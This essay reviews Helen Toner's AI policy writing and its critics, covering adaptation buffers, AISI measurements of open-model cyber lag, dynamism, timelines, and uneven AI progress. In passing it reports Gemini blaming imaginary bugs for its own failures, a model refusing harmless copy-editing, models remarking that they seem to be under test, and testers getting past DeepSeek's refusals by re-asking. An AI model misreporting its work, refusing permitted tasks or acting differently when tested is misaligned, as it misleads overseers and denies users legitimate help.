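They also try to explain why governments neglect resilience, something Toner's essay doesn't do. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive branch and puts the burden on the firms that created the risk. This makes resilience harder to achieve than Toner's optimistic list of tasks for local governments and startups might suggest.

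Kapoor and Narayanan's historical evidence is mixed. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people have been freely available for years, and defenders turned them into standard tools. But they also recall a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they don't expect the change brought by AI to be smooth by default, much like the transition period Toner describes.

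The essay never mentions Toner, and she need not have influenced it. Its authors had already proposed resilience as a main defense in the original *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out the same month as her post. Toner and the essay's two authors had all watched cheap models catch up with expensive ones and knew the nuclear comparison.

The closest match to Toner's concept comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders "preparation time" to use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This is the same idea as Toner's adaptation buffer, but AISI doesn't mention her or use her term, and its researchers could easily have thought of it independently,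 since measuring the lag is their job.

### A buffer of four to seven months

AISI's measurements show how long such a buffer can be. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested them on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

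| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

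AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking that it had tested. Open models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The result for the short tasks is firmer than the one for simulated networks, because AISI has only a few such networks and none had defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

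DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who just asked again when it sometimes refused a task. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices.

Toner's buffer can start before any model has the capability, so it can be longer than the lag between releases. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the short tasks four months later, in June. If someone had clearly predicted that level of skill in August 2025, defenders would have had ten months. This is why Toner cares about forecasting, which may be the easier way to gain time because it doesn't require anyone to hold back a model.

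The end of the buffer is also unclear. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which uses AISI's figures, distinguishes among the lag between releases, the time a capable attacker needs to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model, and the time anyone needs to put an attack or a defense into practice. An attacker who gets around the safeguards on a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one, and a good defensive tool doesn't protect anyone until they install it.

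Even so, a gap of four to seven months is a problem for Toner's plan. A software company can fix a lot of bugs in that time, especially with a frontier model to find them. But nobody can retrain the operators of a country's power grids and water plants in four months, or replace their old systems. If gaps stay this short, the slower measures on her list have to start long before anyone can point to a particular dangerous model. Starting early would be sensible, but the buffer would then be for finishing preparations rather than beginning them.

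The short gap is a bigger problem for permanent nonproliferation, since it suggests that controls would have to tighten quickly to keep working. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on releasing such models wouldn't have stopped them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would cooperate, because it doesn't want to arm terrorists either. They could also object that AISI measured the gap while companies were free to publish these models, so the measurement is weak evidence of how long the gap would be if governments stopped them.

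This strengthens the case for temporary delay. When open models trail by five months, holding them back for another six more than doubles the time to prepare, and Toner's essay already supports delays of that kind. How long a delay is worth having depends on how well society uses the time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes society's readiness in its rule for releases, so a model that is too dangerous to release now could become acceptable once society is prepared for it.

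The more important test is whether open models can match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. If open models trailed these by the same 4 to 7 months, their equivalents would have been due between August and November. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open developers would match those jumps. It planned to test the next candidate, Kimi K3, after the expected release of its weights at the end of July.

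## The essays on dynamism, timelines and uneven progress, and their critics

When Toner wrote against nonproliferation in April 2025, she had in mind *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), by the libertarian writer Virginia Postrel. She didn't mention it until five weeks later, in the essay on dynamism that AI Frontiers also published. She had read the book on the advice of Adam Thierer, a libertarian who works on AI policy, and was surprised by how well it explained the fights over AI safety in 2023 and 2024.

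### Dynamism and stasis

Postrel sorts people by how they want the future to come about. Dynamists want a world of "constant creation, discovery, and competition" and accept that it will be messy. Stasists value stability and control, and want detailed rules for each new situation. Both groups include people on the left and the right. In the trade disputes of the 1990s, free-traders faced opposition from both conservatives worried about sovereignty and leftists worried about social justice.

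Toner thinks this captures what critics dislike about AI safety better than the critics usually do. Critics often call its advocates anti-technology, but the ones she knows are nerdy early adopters. Others call them "safetyists" who want to eliminate all risk, which she thinks hardly fits a community that loves long-shot bets with huge payoffs. She objects instead that some AI safety policies, and some of the community's general mood, depend on putting somebody in control.

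Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", probably her least favorite paper on existential risk. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that destroys civilization by default, and Bostrom writes that a general defense against such inventions would require watching everyone in the world in real time. When Toner criticizes the paper, people ask her for an alternative. She answers in a footnote that if black balls are real, humanity is probably finished anyway. She doesn't explain why surveillance would fail, so a supporter of Bostrom could reply that a small chance of survival is worth having. Her better answer is that many dangerous inventions are probably gray, with risks that depend on how society handles them, and that it would be a mistake to treat them all as black.

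She also sees stasism in nonproliferation, in the common assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects (perhaps only one), and in the 2023 push to make developers get a license before training a frontier model. She helped run two workshops on licensing that August and concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time. She also objects to asking people for their "theory of victory". In nearly every one she has heard, a single project builds human-level AI, and what happens afterward is left for later.

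Toner doesn't think AI safety is inherently stasist or its fears silly. She thinks AI could itself end dynamism if people used it to seize power, if AI systems took over, or if humans gradually gave up making decisions. This concern with human agency is her addition to Postrel, who doesn't write about it directly. A booming economy of AI inventors wouldn't count as dynamic to her if humans were dead or powerless, and averting catastrophe by concentrating power wouldn't count as a success.

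Toner writes of solutions, "I don't really have them," but she goes through Postrel's five characteristics of dynamist rules and finds some existing AI policies that fit.

| What dynamist rules do | Policies that Toner thinks fit |
|---|---|
| Let individuals and groups act on what they know | Transparency, whistleblower protections, open models |
| Apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways | – |
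| Allow credible, lasting and enforceable commitments | Transparency, whistleblower protections, third-party audits |
| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, whistleblower protections, open models |
| Leave room for people to create competing sets of more specific rules | Third-party audits |

She would also keep the idea of building defensive technologies first, though she can't match it to any of the five. All of these policies already had supporters, and someone could back the whole list without knowing Postrel's work. Deciding what to rule out is harder. Toner wants "some precautionary friction" before companies openly release frontier models, and calls this a narrow exception. It covers few models, but they are the ones people argue about, and she doesn't say how much friction a government could add before it became the kind of control she objects to.

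### Manheim's reply

David Manheim, who writes a Substack about cooperation, put off his next planned post to respond to her essay. He calls it excellent and agrees that she has found an important dividing line, but he thinks dynamism is more fragile than its admirers realize.

Manheim thinks rapid technological change can make cooperation break down across a whole society. Someone rolling dice can plan because they know the odds, even though they don't know what number will come up. Similarly, people who deal with each other repeatedly under stable rules can learn to cooperate, because they have time to work out what game they are playing. If the rules and rewards keep changing, they can't tell what cooperation is worth, and they stop cooperating.

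He then applies the point to Postrel, whose rules call for lasting commitments and for people to build their own competing sets of rules. Both take time. If AI keeps changing what people can do, freedom for the AI industry could destroy the conditions for dynamism everywhere else. Manheim finds the same worry in Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which warned that accelerating change would leave people disoriented and societies dysfunctional. He thinks the past two decades of the internet, social media and algorithmic feeds arguably proved Toffler right, though about 30 years later than he predicted.

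Manheim thinks governments obstruct housing, energy and transport too much, and that more of them would change the world in mostly predictable ways. He doesn't want to slow everything down, but he objects to treating AI and synthetic biology as the same kind of progress. He also rejects moderate speed as a compromise, because people want progress without the harms and instability, and he considers a moderate amount of both a mediocre result.

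Like Toner, he dislikes Bostrom's urn metaphor, because it assumes one person drawing one ball at a time, while in reality many people pursue many technologies at once. He pictures a landscape of possible technologies that a society moves through. Most steps hardly change how people live, but a few open several very different paths. For example, machine vision and huge datasets make a stable surveillance state possible without making it inevitable. Some places, such as extinction or permanent dictatorship, have no way out. The faster a society moves, the less time it has to settle into anything stable.

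Most of this answers Postrel and people who celebrate acceleration for its own sake. Toner had already written that dynamism is no help to people who are dead or disempowered, and Manheim says he doesn't think they disagree. The threats to a dynamic future that Toner describes all involve someone or something gaining too much power. Manheim adds a reason to worry about speed even if nobody seizes power, which also strengthens Toner's case for adaptation buffers.

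His remedy is weaker. He wants a culture that celebrates building but treats smarter-than-human AI as a choice for society, so that the people most willing to take risks can't make that choice alone. He also says he doesn't want better planning or more regulatory choke points. But if society said no and a company went ahead, somebody would have to stop it, which would bring back the control Toner was trying to avoid. Both admit they don't have a solution.

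Toner doesn't appear to have answered. The only comment under the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is an automated summary. Another forum user reposted her passage on the five rules and really liked them as part of a vision for a future with human-level AI. The rules are Postrel's, so Toner's contribution was to introduce them to readers who might never have read Postrel's book.

Web searches turned up no response from Postrel or Thierer. Thierer published an essay called "Defending Technological Dynamism & the Freedom to Innovate in the Age of AI" on June 6, 2025, less than four weeks after Toner's, according to the Civitas Institute's *Adam Thierer* page. The timing suggests his essay may have been prompted by hers, but he need not have taken the word "dynamism" from her. In R Street's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he names Postrel's book as the one that most shaped his conception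 of the future. Others had also returned to the book before Toner did. *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024) reports that Postrel had just presented the book's ideas at a conference in Berkeley, and calls it one of the most insightful books of our time.

Toner was in effect offering critics of AI safety a better version of their own complaint. It isn't clear that accelerationists, the critics with most reason to want it, ever adopted it. Manheim and the forum user who liked the rules were both writing for effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI. Toner expected some hostility, and in a footnote she tells anyone still "raging" at her for supposedly firing Altman in a safetyist plot that the board fired him because he wasn't consistently candid. Anger about the firing, or about her ties to effective altruism, doesn't address anything in the essay.

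### How long is a "long" timeline?

The newsletter's first essay describes how far the debate over AI timelines has moved. Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant that advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30, so they considered preparation a waste of time and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labor conditions.

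Toner thinks that disagreement was sensible at the time. By 2025, though, even the cautious forecasts pointed to the 2030s, which left little time to prepare. The preparations she wanted included better ways to measure and control AI systems, independent checks on them, and more technical expertise in government.

One exception is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whom Forethought gives as a good example of someone with long timelines. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which is well outside the 2030s and so a counterexample to Toner's date. But 2045 was only 20 years away, which would once have counted as a short timeline, so his estimate also illustrates her larger point.

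The main objection came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who thought that only people Toner knew of in tech circles had shortened their timelines. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied, "not in our lifetimes". The commenter conceded that the physicists might not know what the latest AI could do, but added that people in tech might not know how hard physics is.

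The commenter is right that Toner was describing a small group, and that predicting when AI will replace a physicist takes more than expertise in AI. But laughter is weak evidence about when that will happen, and Toner could at least point to measurements.

In her talk on unresolved debates, Toner discussed a chart from METR, an organization that tests AI models. It shows the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. That length was doubling every seven months, which would mean month-long tasks by 2030. Toner thought the latest data might show the growth speeding up.

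If the trend held, a forecast of the late 2030s would look cautious, but the chart doesn't show when AI will match people at everything. Toner warned in the same talk that a tool that succeeds half the time may not be useful, and that METR's tasks mostly involve software and lack the context of a real job. Computational physicists write a lot of software, so the chart is more relevant to their work than to most people's, although a research career involves more than writing software.

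Toner soon lost interest in arguing about when human-level AI would arrive. She skipped the subject in the talk on unresolved debates, two months after the launch, because she didn't find it productive. By October, she was suggesting that people ask how crazy things will get, and how soon.

### Whether AI will remain a tool

In her launch-week post on steerability, Toner distinguished the question of whether developers can steer an AI system at all from the question of where they should steer it. This distinction helps with her question in "Unresolved debates" about whether it will keep making sense to think of AI as a tool.

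The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic of AI risk, expects future systems to stay under control because people will set objectives and guardrails that the systems can't deviate from. If developers can't yet reliably steer what they build, he is assuming what is in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more carefully that AI is a tool that people can and should control. Toner urges anyone who disagrees to take this view seriously because it described nearly all the AI of the time. For example, people opened ChatGPT, asked a question and closed it again. If AI stays like that, its own goals hardly matter, and policy can focus on the people using it.

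She then explains why it might not stay like that. Developers produce an AI model by running algorithms over data, and they can't explain the result piece by piece, as engineers can with a phone. Some models had begun to generate remarks that they seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, that defeats the purpose of testing it, a problem that doesn't arise when checking whether a phone is waterproof. Companies also have strong financial reasons to build AI that can complete large, vague tasks with little supervision.

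A system that could do that would be very different from a chatbot that answers one question at a time. But a system can work alone for a long time without having aims of its own, as an autopilot does when it flies a plane across an ocean.

Toner's middle position avoids that problem. She suggests thinking of AI as an optimization process, like a market or a bureaucracy. People don't pick up a market and put it away like a tool, and they can ask what it is optimizing for without believing it has a mind. The comparison leaves open how much control people would keep over AI, since governments regulate some markets well and others badly.

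### Jaggedness

In the October talk, Toner considered whether AI might keep getting better while remaining bad at a confusing mix of things, a possibility that people tend to skip when they argue about timelines. Leading models in 2024 got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another experiment, Google's Gemini sold T-shirts online and attributed its troubles to technical bugs, but nearly all of the bugs were imaginary and the real problem was that it couldn't click properly.

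Examples like these date quickly, so Toner's case depends more on her reasons for thinking the unevenness might last. Developers can train AI very effectively on math and code because the answers are easy to check, but a plan for a child's summer is harder to check. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, but it's harder to supply everything that Toner's colleague who manages CSET's finances has to know, such as which of Georgetown's guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception. Some systems also have to withstand hackers or a foreign military, while nobody is trying to sabotage the AI a scientist uses in the lab.

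Physical work is another obstacle, and Toner thinks it affects many jobs that people call purely cognitive. Her husband is a chemist who builds and rebuilds his own equipment. When she last visited his lab, part of the equipment had a takeout container taped to it. She doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on tinkering could advise him as well as an experienced colleague on a video call. One reader who taught an electronics lab course over Zoom during the pandemic found it nearly impossible.

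If AI's abilities stay uneven, the order in which they develop matters a great deal. Toner, who trained as a chemical engineer, compares this to mixing hot and cold fluid, which will end up lukewarm but can swirl violently first. Her most practical conclusion is that, if progress is jagged, people who hope to use AI for cyberdefense, biodefense or safety research should push now so that those abilities arrive early, rather than wait for better models as they could if progress were even.

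Toner's view is hard to test because almost any outcome would fit it. She expects AI to improve in most areas, some unevenness will always remain, and she doesn't say how much would prove her right. A better test is her suspicion that AI will radically change the economy in other ways before there is a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could replace any employee who works from home.

Schneider largely agreed with her in the ChinaTalk interview. He wondered why more people don't accept the idea and pointed to the money behind AI hype. Toner thought the main reason was that people judge AI by human standards and assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for everyone. Schneider also argued that companies wouldn't be hiring so many AI engineers if AI could do their jobs. But companies might hire even more engineers if AI made each of them more productive, which weakens this argument.

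Toner told him that lasting jaggedness would reduce the chance of a sudden takeoff, such as an automated researcher making ten years of progress in six months, and would give governments time to experiment and adapt. She wasn't certain the jaggedness would last and thought governments should also consider faster, more even progress. A government that relied on having time would be badly unprepared if progress sped up.

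The blogger Nils Durner, in *AI Jaggedness vs Transition Turbulence*, calls the talk "a useful correction" and adds a cause that Toner left out. What a model can do also depends on who is asking. Vetted life scientists can get detailed answers to sensitive questions that the same model would refuse to answer for others. While Durner was testing the safety of one OpenAI model, another refused to help him with harmless copy-editing. Companies create this unevenness on purpose or as a side effect of their safety rules, so it could last even if researchers solved every technical problem on Toner's list. It also gives power to whoever decides which users get the full model.
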